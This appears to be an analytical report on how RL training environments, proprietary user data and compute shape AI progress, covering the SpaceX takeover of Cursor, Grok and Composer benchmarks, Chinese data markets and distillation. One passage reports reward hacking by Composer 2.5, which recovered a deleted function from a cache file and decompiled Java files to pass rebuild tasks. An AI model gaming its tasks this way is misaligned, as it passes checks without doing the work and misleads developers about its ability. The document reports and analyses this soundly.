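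Other experiments found much smaller benefits from extra environments. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports that RL on 50 environments raised a 4-billion-weight model's average score from 49.2 to 50.2, and RL on 300 raised it only to 50.4. Linking the environments into multi-step problems helped more. The model scored 50.8 with 50 linked environments, higher than with 300 separate ones, and 51.9 with 300 linked environments.

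*EnvFactory* (2026) compared 50, 75 and 85 environments for teaching models to use software tools. It reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a larger gain from the first even if returns were constant.

These results are compatible if the benefit depends on how different the environments are from one another. Going from fifty similar puzzles to three hundred may add little, while training on eight unrelated programs helps much more than training on one. An analyst comparing two developers would therefore learn little from how many environments each owns.

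### Do the gains carry over to other domains?

Ord expects RL to produce narrow skills. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at one game, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects at once, including many that developers had not targeted. Ord suggests that as developers rely more on RL, high scores on the skills they train will be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities.

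The experimental evidence is mixed. Zeng's environments consisted of puzzles, algorithms and mathematical problems, and none resembled the benchmarks, yet the trained model improved on average across tests of mathematics, coding and logic. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and the other on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments that exercise different skills. The second copy did better on mathematics, which neither had practised, and was more likely to solve a coding problem at least once in ten tries.

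*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) gives some support to Ord's view. Models that absorbed more specialised knowledge from RL tended to do worse outside their training domain, but the size of the loss depended on the environment. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, transferred well even to simulated science experiments. Environments that require the model to both take in a lot of information and plan many steps ahead seemed to preserve general ability best. The researchers tested few domains and call their evidence indicative.

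Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that skills also transfer well between closely related domains in a much larger model, since the model made most of its gain in hacking without training on any security tasks.

Demand for training tasks also suggests that skills learned on one kind of task don't fully transfer to others. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Several interviewees expected rapid growth in tasks based on office software, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. If practice in coding had made models equally good at this work, developers would have little reason to pay for these tasks. Kan and colleagues report that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said current algorithms are enough to automate office work if developers have enough of the right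 kinds of data. This also implies that each kind of work needs its own data.

An advantage in coding environments probably extends to related skills such as logic or hacking, but a rival could still lead in finance or medicine.

### Will better environments cause a jump in ability?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, predicts in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that better environments will drive a substantial part of future progress but will continue the current trend in AI ability rather than exceed it. He thinks they already drove much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. He therefore argues against expecting a sudden leap on the grounds that most environments have been poor until now. The steady trend consists of many separate advances, each of which looks dramatic to the people working on it.

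One objection is that developers only recently began to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit is still to come. Greenblatt replies that developers are taking the people and money for environments from other work that was nearly as productive. He allows an exception if developers have so far captured little of the value of good environments and environments are a much better investment than the alternatives, but he saw little public evidence for this.

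When discussing badly run training runs, he also equates a fourfold multiplier with about half a year of progress. By that measure, the multipliers of 1.4 to 1.7 found by He et al. are worth six to ten weeks. Developers would notice such a gain, but it would hardly show as a jump in a chart of AI progress. His exception better fits Zeng's experiment with the saturated model, where new environments helped a great deal after more compute had almost stopped helping. Leading developers might be in the same position if they run far more RL than their supply of tasks can support.

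In a comment, Greenblatt also said that Mechanize's price forecast probably overstated spending on the average environment by a factor of ten or more. He estimated the compute cost of training on one hard coding task at $10 to $1,000, arguing that most rollouts are shorter than Mechanize assumed and that API prices exceed the developer's costs. Judging by July 2026 prices, Mechanize was right about the best coding tasks, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because Greenblatt was writing about the average.

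His broader expectation that AI progress would continue at a fairly steady rate has held up less well, because METR found an acceleration in OpenAI's perplexity figures. But those figures measure pre-training, so better environments cannot directly explain the acceleration.

Meta may provide a more direct test. In May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to build RL tasks and environments full-time, after the first model from its rebuilt AI team lagged behind open models on most benchmarks. A sudden improvement would support the view that a developer short of good tasks can improve quickly once it gets them. But Meta is also adding computing capacity and hiring researchers from its rivals, so even a large improvement would not show how much the tasks contributed.

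## What happened when a company rich in chips bought one rich in user data?

In August 2026 SpaceX completed a $60 billion takeover of Cursor, a code-editor company that trains its models on programmers' responses. SpaceX had acquired the Colossus computing clusters when it absorbed the AI developer xAI in February, but xAI's Grok models were weak at programming. Cursor had a large supply of training tasks and detailed records of how programmers work, but it said it lacked the chips to make full use of those records. The case allows a comparison between what each company achieved alone and what they achieved together.

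### What Cursor built before the deal

Cursor began as a modified version of Microsoft's VS Code editor and sold access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By early 2026 Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was taking Cursor's customers, according to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*. Cursor's own Composer models made it less dependent on suppliers that were also competitors.

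Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from an open-weight model instead of pre-training one from scratch. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose the model. One test, FreshBench, used questions from sessions in which an earlier Composer had needed to look something up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 83.2%, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 68.9%. DeepSeek's model was better at predicting Cursor's private code, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

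Cursor then continued the model's pre-training on mostly code, then ran RL on a mix of simulated coding tasks that reflected the most common uses of its product. During RL, Cursor ran a copy of its production servers, so the model practised with nearly the same tools as in customers' sessions. User data can therefore improve training environments even when the model never trains on a live session.

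The table compares Composer 2 with its starting point and with a leading model of the time. The main figures come from Cursor's tests, and each model's developer reported those in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

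The extra training raised Kimi K2.5's score by 25 points on CursorBench and by 14 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of bug fixing, the gain was 9 points over the score Cursor measured for Kimi K2.5, but less than 1 point over the score Moonshot reported.

The largest gain, 25 points, came on CursorBench, a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in the SWE-bench tests, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor argues that these tasks are closer to real work. They also resemble the work that Cursor chose to train on, so the 25 points overstate the general gain in programming ability.

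We also can't credit the whole gain to data. Cursor's own training stages used roughly three-quarters of Composer 2's total training compute, according to the technology site Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026). If so, Composer 2 took about four times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Cursor also got Moonshot's pre-training for free, and leaving that compute out of the count would inflate the multiplier, as with distillation.

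### What the Qwen experiment shows

Cursor also ran a smaller experiment on how its two training stages interact. It took a 30-billion-weight Qwen coding model from Alibaba and gave three copies different amounts of continued pre-training: small, medium and large. Each copy then went through the same brief fine-tuning and RL run. The lower a copy's loss on Cursor's private code before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

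Continued pre-training on code therefore raises what a given amount of RL compute achieves. But the versions that saw more code also used more compute, and Cursor did not train a version on ordinary public text, so the experiment does not show whether Cursor's data was better than code that anyone could download. The experiment also used only three versions of one fairly small model.

### More tasks on the same base

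Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of task, a model deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. Composer had started to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run.

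The larger supply of tasks also produced new kinds of reward hacking. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. On another task it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring, so increasing the number of tasks 25-fold also required work to check them.

Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the Coding Agent Index, a set of programming tests run by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis. It ranked third, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, each in its developer's own programming tool (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*). Cursor, which developed Composer, had never pre-trained a large model from scratch.

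More chips may explain part of the improvement. In April, xAI agreed to rent Cursor tens of thousands of chips to train its latest model, according to The American Bazaar.

### The trade

When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX on 21 April 2026, it said it had wanted to push training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". It also said that each earlier increase in compute had produced a more capable model. Composer 1.5, for example, used over 20 times as much RL as the first version.

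SpaceX, by contrast, had plenty of computing power, but few people were using its models. It claimed that Colossus had the computing power of a million H100 chips, more than the 0.6 million that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. The investor Tunguz estimated that Anthropic processed more than 100 times xAI's volume. Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts* reports that Musk had admitted Grok was "currently behind in coding". xAI had hired two of Cursor's senior engineering leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, earlier in the year.

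Under the April agreement, SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). Cursor halted a funding round in which it had been discussing raising $2 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. SpaceX used its option in June, two trading days after it listed on Nasdaq, and paid entirely in shares (IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026)). The takeover closed on 14 August.

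The $60 billion paid for more than data. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) wrote that SpaceX was buying Cursor's model, its access to customers and its "data flywheel", the loop in which usage improves the product and attracts more usage. Cursor's business was also growing fast, and it brought SpaceX $608 million of revenue between the closing date and the end of September, according to a SpaceX filing cited in 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). That is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

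### Grok before and after

The companies released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July 2026, five weeks before the takeover closed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model's training set included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how programmers and AI agents work with code and software tools. Even two trillion tokens would be about 13% of a typical training set of 15 trillion, though records of coding sessions probably contain a lot of repetition.

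Online training of Cursor's Tab model needs users' responses to the current version, but a record of a programmer and an agent fixing a bug can still be useful as training text after the agent has been replaced. The companies also trained Grok 4.5 on research papers, science problems and office work, because they wanted a general model, not another coding specialist. Groups of AI agents built many of the model's RL environments from engineers' specifications.

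Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines tests of programming, science and office work. The table gives Grok's standing on it.

| Date | Newest Grok model mentioned | Score | Leading rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 38 | Only two developers had a model above 50 in early June |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 54 | GPT-5.6 Sol 59, Kimi K3 57, Claude Opus 4.8 56 |
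| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 61 | Claude Opus 5 63, Claude Fable 5 62, GPT-5.6 Sol about 61 |
| 27 October 2026, new tests | None in the top six | 50 or lower | Claude Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, Gemini 4 Argon 50 |

Grok 4.5's gain of 16 points moved SpaceX's AI unit, by then called SpaceXAI, from well behind the leaders to third among developers, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 a month later, having used Grok 4.5 to help optimise the new model's fine-tuning on science and programming (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Grok 4.6 scored seven points above Grok 4.5's original 54, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put the gap at five, which implies that it had rescored the older model at about 56.

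On the day the takeover closed, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. But he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after more training on a large stock of SpaceX's own data (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). He also called the company's training corpus strong and unique (The Standard, *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*).

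Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, did not fulfil this prediction, even by its developer's own figures. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that it scored 46.3% on a new version of CursorBench, compared with 51.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On long command-line jobs, Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 57.9%. But Grok 4.7 led in two specialised areas, electrical engineering (64.0% against 56.4%) and legal work (19.6% against 6.7%).

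SpaceXAI attributes Grok 4.7's improvement to a larger base model and a longer RL run on harder tasks, so the engineering result may not be due to SpaceX's private data. The model also led in legal work, where SpaceX has no obvious data advantage.

In October Artificial Analysis replaced much of its index with harder tests, so the new scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's best model came next at 50, so any Grok model it had tested scored 50 or lower (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Artificial Analysis page for Grok 4.6 now lists a score of 31, below the median of 43 for models at similar prices. Grok had stayed near the top for only a few weeks, although the company still had both Colossus and Cursor's data.

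### How much of the gain came from Cursor's data?

Grok 4.5 differed from Grok 4.3 in much more than its data. It was three times as large, with 1.5 trillion weights, according to Musk, whose figure Artificial Analysis repeats. Cursor's researchers had joined the project and brought their training methods, and the companies had built new RL environments. They also probably used far more compute. Cursor had said in its Composer 2.5 post that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor did not name the model, but Grok 4.5 was the first that the companies released together.

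A calculation shows why the scores can't tell us the compute multiplier. If training compute grew by a factor of g and everything else contributed a multiplier of m, the gain in points is:

Δ = b × log₁₀(g × m)

As before, b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. If Grok 4.5 used ten times as much compute as Grok 4.3 (g = 10), the 16-point gain gives a multiplier m of 4 if b is 10, and of 1, meaning that only compute helped, if b is 16. Nobody outside the company knows g, and nobody has published b for this index. Even a reliable value of m would include the effects of Cursor's staff and methods as well as its data.

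Some of Grok 4.5's results point to these other causes. On a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy rose from 35% to 52%, but its hallucination rate, or how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, rose from 25% to 54%. Artificial Analysis says this pattern is common in larger models, which recall more facts and also answer more confidently.

Grok 4.5 also used far fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. It used 1.9 million per task on the Coding Agent Index, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 million for Fable 5. Cursor had trained Composer 2 with a penalty for long rollouts, which taught it habits such as making several tool calls at once. If the companies used the same penalty for Grok 4.5, its low token use would come from Cursor's training method rather than its logs.

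The contribution to programming ability also looks smaller when we start from Composer instead of Grok 4.3. Composer 2.5 scored two points below GPT-5.5 on the Coding Agent Index, and Grok 4.5 later tied GPT-5.5 at 76. Composer 2.5's raw score of 63 can't be compared directly with that 76, because Artificial Analysis replaced one of the index's three tests in between. Relative to GPT-5.5, the larger joint model improved on Composer 2.5 by only about two points. Much of what Colossus added was probably breadth, since Grok 4.5 was also strong at office work and customer service, which Composer was not built for.

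Other developers caught up at the same time without owning Cursor. Six developers had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index by 17 July, up from two in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 57, three points above Grok 4.5, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached 51. Moonshot may have trained on Claude's answers, which makes its comparison with Grok 4.5 imperfect. Still, a developer could evidently make a similar advance that summer by other means.

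Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, is the least useful evidence on Grok 4.5. The company disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data. CursorBench tasks come from work on that codebase, so the model may have recognised files or remembered parts of solutions. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear, left the benchmark out of its published comparison and removed the code from the data for future models. Artificial Analysis did not use CursorBench, so the leak does not directly affect its tests.

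SpaceXAI has not published an ablation that would isolate the value of Cursor's logs.

### What the trade suggests about data and chips

The deal shows what each company thought it was missing. Cursor had already come close to the leaders in programming, yet it gave up its independence partly to get more chips. SpaceX had enough computing capacity to lease some to Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but it still offered $10 billion just to work with Cursor. If more chips could easily have made up for missing data, SpaceX could instead have used the capacity it was leasing out.

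This fits the idea that data and compute are complements, meaning that more chips make good logs and tasks more valuable, and vice versa. Anthropic and Google fit the pattern too, because they already had strong models and many users and were still willing to rent chips from a competitor.

The evidence is weak, though, because prices reflect what managers expected from the data, not what it achieved. Both companies also had other reasons for the deal. Cursor depended on suppliers that competed with it, and SpaceX gained revenue and customers as well as logs. Combining their resources brought Grok close to the best models, but only for a time.

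SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on Cursor's data and released it before its takeover of Cursor closed, so it did not need ownership to use the data. Ownership gives it control over the future supply, which depends on programmers continuing to use the product. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build on 30 November 2026 but kept the software that runs its coding agents. The product still offers models from Anthropic and Google, which now compete directly with its owner.

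OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November but extended access without giving a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Many programmers chose Cursor because it let them switch between companies' models. If competitors withdraw theirs, some users may leave, and SpaceX would lose part of the data supply it paid for.

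## Can rivals get equivalent data by other means?

SpaceX got Cursor's data by taking over the whole company, but a developer that lacks good data has cheaper options. It can buy from the same suppliers as its rivals, train on the answers of a rival's models, have its own models write the data, or use data that others publish or leak.

### Buying from the same vendors

More than 35 start-ups sell training environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Larger firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-produced text and ratings, now sell them too. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A vendor can sell the same environment to several developers or to only one. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much.

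A vendor would charge something like this premium for any data, because it has to make up for the customers it turns away. The premium is therefore weaker evidence of the advantage exclusive data brings than Dagher (2026) suggests in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*. Suppose five developers would each pay $500,000 for a set of tasks. Selling to all five earns $2.5 million, so the vendor will ask about that much for exclusivity, however useful the tasks are. The premium is more informative when a developer pays it, since the developer must believe that keeping the tasks from its rivals is worth the extra $2 million.

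An exclusive contract covers only the tasks in it, so a rival can order similar ones from one of many other vendors. Anthropic often becomes the first customer of a new environment company, gives it an exclusive contract and sometimes advises it on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel think that Anthropic wants many vendors so that competition pushes prices down. If so, its purchases are making some kinds of environments cheaper for everyone.

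Meta's deal with Scale AI shows how hard it is to cut rivals off from a supplier. Scale had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024 from developers across the industry. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several other developers switched vendors because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting. Meta gained Scale's staff but didn't deprive anyone of data for long.

Some data is harder to buy. He Yunzhong, who leads research on post-training and evaluation at Scale AI, says in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* that developers quickly bought up the expert-written rubrics that were easy to get. Each developer now wants something different, he says, so a set built for one may not suit another. Sun Yiyou, a Berkeley researcher in the same discussion, thinks the supply of expert judgement is far from exhausted. Developers are also building more environments themselves, partly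 to keep their training priorities secret.

Google has a further advantage because it owns Docs, Sheets and Maps and doesn't need to buy copies of them. It has also limited how fast outsiders can scrape products such as Gmail, which makes it harder for them to build realistic imitations.

### What Chinese developers buy from American firms

The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes investigation that EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate figure for training environments. For comparison, Anthropic alone had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments.

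On 11 November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine American companies, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, in connection with work for Chinese developers. It said the evidence varied by company, and the list does not establish that all nine sold environments. Its most specific finding was that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but says they bring in less than 1% of revenue, as Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. He rejected accusations from critics, including the founders of competitors Scale AI and Micro1, that Mercor was helping Chinese companies copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, so 1% would be about $6 million. If the $500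 million estimate is right, nearly all of that money must go to other vendors. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win clients that include Chinese developers, according to Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

The only result Mercor has published on how much these purchases improve a model is a seller's evidence about its own product. Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5, an open-weight Alibaba model with 397 billion weights. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor did not compare its tasks with free ones at the same compute, so we can't calculate a multiplier. The gain does suggest that a buyer can improve a model considerably with fewer than two thousand tasks.

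Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they give no measurements. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), however, reports that Moonshot seldom buys data from outside. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot made a few important purchases.

American law hardly restricts this trade. The Justice Department bars bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, so it doesn't apply to most training environments. Dagher wants the government to ban direct sales to listed Chinese developers and to make vendors check who their other customers are. He argues that enforcement would be practical because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers. By one industry count, four American companies hold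 more than 75% of the market. China may impose its own limits, since its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about restricting transfers of key training data abroad.

### China's own data market

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Developers told him that the data on sale was relatively poor and that they mostly built their own RL data, according to notes on his trip by the blogger bayesiansapien (2026). By November, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were buying more data from outside, and DeepSeek had created jobs for data buyers. Huxiu estimates that the Chinese market is half a year to a year behind Silicon Valley's.

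The table gives reported prices, with dollar amounts at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| What the money buys | Price in yuan | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A question and answer in law, medicine or programming, from a contractor | 50 | about $7 |
| A professional's work on one task, on Alibaba's or ByteDance's platform | 100 to 500 | $15 to $75 |
| A record of what a user did in an application | 1,000 to 3,000 | $150 to $440 |
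| A complete record of a piece of office work | about 10,000 | about $1,500 |

The second row shows what the platforms pay workers, and the others show what developers pay suppliers. Alibaba's platform, Siriser, and ByteDance's, Xpert, both keep broad rights to reuse the work commercially, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). The Chinese government supports this kind of work, and in June 2026 its National Data Administration called for experts to take a larger part in preparing training data.

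The user records in the table let a developer without a popular product buy some of the data that a popular product collects. When the founder of a profitable application asked a friend at DeepSeek where the technology was going, the friend suggested that he sell his data. Ten thousand records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan ($1.5 million to $4.4 million). A model can learn to imitate these records, or a developer can build training tasks from them, but they can't replace the live user responses that Cursor's Tab model needs.

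Suppliers also buy the emails, chats and business records of bankrupt companies and use them to build simulated workplaces. One supplier, Humanlaya, looks for records from companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. The records cover what employees did but seldom why, so suppliers hire experts to fill in some of the reasoning. A simulated workplace also can't react to new decisions as a real business would.

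The cheap end of the data market works badly. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) follows a Beijing developer's order for 100,000 questions and answers, which cost 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan per item, and a second contractor did so at 12 to 15 yuan. The students who wrote the answers received 1.5 to 3 yuan, or 3% to 6% of what the developer paid. Buyers usually inspect 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the contractors did the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts.

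Developers run ablations on each supplier's data and permanently drop suppliers whose data adds nothing, but they keep the results private. Their assessments don't always agree. Some developers judge a delivery by reading samples or training a very small model, and the same data sometimes helps one developer and not another, as we would expect if a dataset's value depends on what data the developer already has.

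Huxiu estimates Chinese developers' core budget for advanced data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. This is hard to reconcile with $500 million a year for American vendors, unless much of that money pays for simpler labelling or Huxiu's estimate covers only domestic purchases.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy part of the effect of proprietary data without obtaining the data. The developer writes prompts, sends them to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to predict them token by token. Suppose the weaker model solves a certain kind of task once in a thousand attempts, while the stronger one, after training on good environments, solves it half the time. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the weaker model would generate about 10 million tokens on average before its first success. The stronger model would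 need about 20,000, which would cost 50 cents at Anthropic's price of $25 per million output tokens for Opus 5. The copying developer avoids most of the cost of failed attempts, which the stronger model's developer already paid during training.

A model can also learn more from a successful answer than from a score, because it can learn from every token of the answer and Ord's limit of one bit per rollout doesn't apply. Once imitation has raised the weaker model's pass rate from 0.1% to a few per cent, its developer can continue with ordinary RL.

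In 2024 and 2025, many Chinese developers used distillation, generating large sets of answers and long chains of reasoning with leading models. Huxiu reports that this could quickly bring a model to 80% or 90% of the leaders' performance, but cites no test to support the figure. The remaining gap in effective compute may be larger than it sounds. On Amodei's invented curve, where each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, a model that scores 54% when the leader scores 60% has 90% of the leader's score but half its effective compute.

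American companies and officials have accused several Chinese developers of doing this with their models without permission. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes a report with allegations against each developer:

- DeepSeek allegedly ran an organised campaign from late 2024 to generate synthetic data for its R1 model, which would make its claim to have used very little compute false.
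- Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o's answers to train Kimi K2, and answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.
- Alibaba allegedly distilled several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun face similar accusations.

TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* reports that the Trump administration has also claimed that Moonshot distilled Fable to train Kimi K3. The American companies have lobbied the government instead of suing, because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, so the accusations haven't been tested in a civil trial. Even if they are true, they establish only that the developers used the American models' answers, not how much of K3's ability came from those answers and how much came from Moonshot's own RL.

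A model trained only by distillation has no obvious way to surpass the model it imitates, and it doesn't learn skills that the other model refuses to demonstrate. Kimi K3's early weakness in hacking may be an example. The American companies have also tightened their controls on bulk queries, which has created a trade in their models' answers. Some Chinese vendors use many accounts to collect chains of reasoning from foreign models, clean up the format and sell them as advanced reasoning data. Insiders expect this business to fade as controls tighten further and developers learn to produce such data themselves.

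Researchers disagree about whether China's weak data industry is a cause or a result of distillation. The Center for a New American Security, which Dagher cites, argues that the immature industry forces Chinese developers to collect American models' answers. Huxiu argues that distillation came first, and that easy copying left nobody willing to pay for networks of experts or good simulated workplaces. The two could reinforce each other. Either way, the research centre notes that distillation "spares Chinese developers' own limited compute for other uses".

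### Turning a data shortage into a compute bill

A developer can also have models make the data. SWE-smith, a published method, turns a working program into many repair tasks. A model installs the program. The system then uses a model to add errors to working functions, makes mechanical changes such as deleting a loop, uses a model to undo past repairs, and combines small bugs into larger ones. Tasks can also be built directly from past repairs, but most repairs don't make usable tasks. SWE-smith can plant bugs anywhere a test will catch them. Kourabi and Patel expect that a developer with private code would use both methods on it.

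Cursor went further for Grok 4.5. Its engineers described each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken teams of hundreds of engineers months to build. It doesn't say how many environments it made, what they cost or how they compare with human-made ones. The problems also had to be hard enough that leading models failed at them, which makes checking expensive.

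We can estimate the cost of checking from earlier figures. Suppose a model attempts each candidate task 64 times, at 500,000 tokens per attempt as in Mechanize's calculation. That takes 32 million tokens, which cost $192 at the $6 per million that Cursor charges for Grok 4.5's output. If only one candidate in ten is sound and suitably difficult, each usable task costs $1,920. This is near the top of the $200 to $2,000 range that Barber and Denain heard for most tasks in January 2026. A developer would spend less, because it could discard the worst candidates with cheaper tests first and it pays less for its own compute than customers do.

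In this example nearly all the money goes on compute. A developer with spare chips and few experts can therefore generate tasks, but one that is short of chips has to take compute from training to do so. Buying tasks only partly avoids this, because vendors now use models heavily too. Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. But human expertise is still Mercor's largest expense, because it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who write and judge its data. Those contractors presumably don't count as salaried staff.

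Automation also helps the developers that already have the strongest models, because a developer can use its current model to build environments for the next one, as Cursor did. Rivals can rent a strong model for the same purpose, but its owner can refuse to serve them.

Models can't generate everything, and Cursor's engineers still had to decide which problems were worth solving and what counted as a solution. Brian Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Striker Venture Partners, argues that every environment people design inherits human limitations and can be gamed. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, he expects lasting value to come from real-world measurements, such as laboratory experiments on new materials or robots' attempts at physical work. A rival would need its own laboratories or robots to match such data, and more chips would only partly substitute for them.

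Some of the data on sale is also synthetic. Jinyan Su, a researcher quoted in Huxiu's second article, says most small data start-ups sell model-written text that someone may have glanced at, and describe it as secret know-how. Their customers could make the same data themselves.

### Open collections, staff moves and a breach

Most environment companies keep their products closed, but Prime Intellect publishes its own and runs the Environments Hub, where others can share theirs. The company pays bounties for new environments, including ones based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research tasks. An open collection lowers the multiplier that a private collection of similar tasks can provide. It doesn't help much with expensive office software. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of such software are too buggy to be useful.

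A rival that builds on an open-weight model gets much of what that model learned from its training data. Cursor did this when it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's published model.

Staff carry knowledge between companies too. Li Kuan, founder of the Chinese data company UniPat, previously worked on model training and training materials for Alibaba's Qwen. In September 2026 UniPat, then less than a year old, was reportedly discussing an investment led by Alibaba, with Tencent taking part, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Mercor has hired researchers from OpenAI and other companies for a new research department. People who move can't lawfully take a dataset with them, but they know which data worked and how to build more of it, which may save a rival many failed experiments.

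Shared suppliers also create a risk of leaks. In March 2026 intruders broke into Mercor through outside software it relied on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Huxiu reports that they took four terabytes of data and that a class-action lawsuit followed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. It is hard to judge the data's value for training from its size. Four terabytes of plain text would be about a trillion tokens, but the count would be much lower if the files included video or personal records.

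Mercor supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a breach there could expose several developers' plans at once. Most customers seem to have stayed. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July the company was negotiating to double its valuation and had bought Deeptune, which makes training environments.

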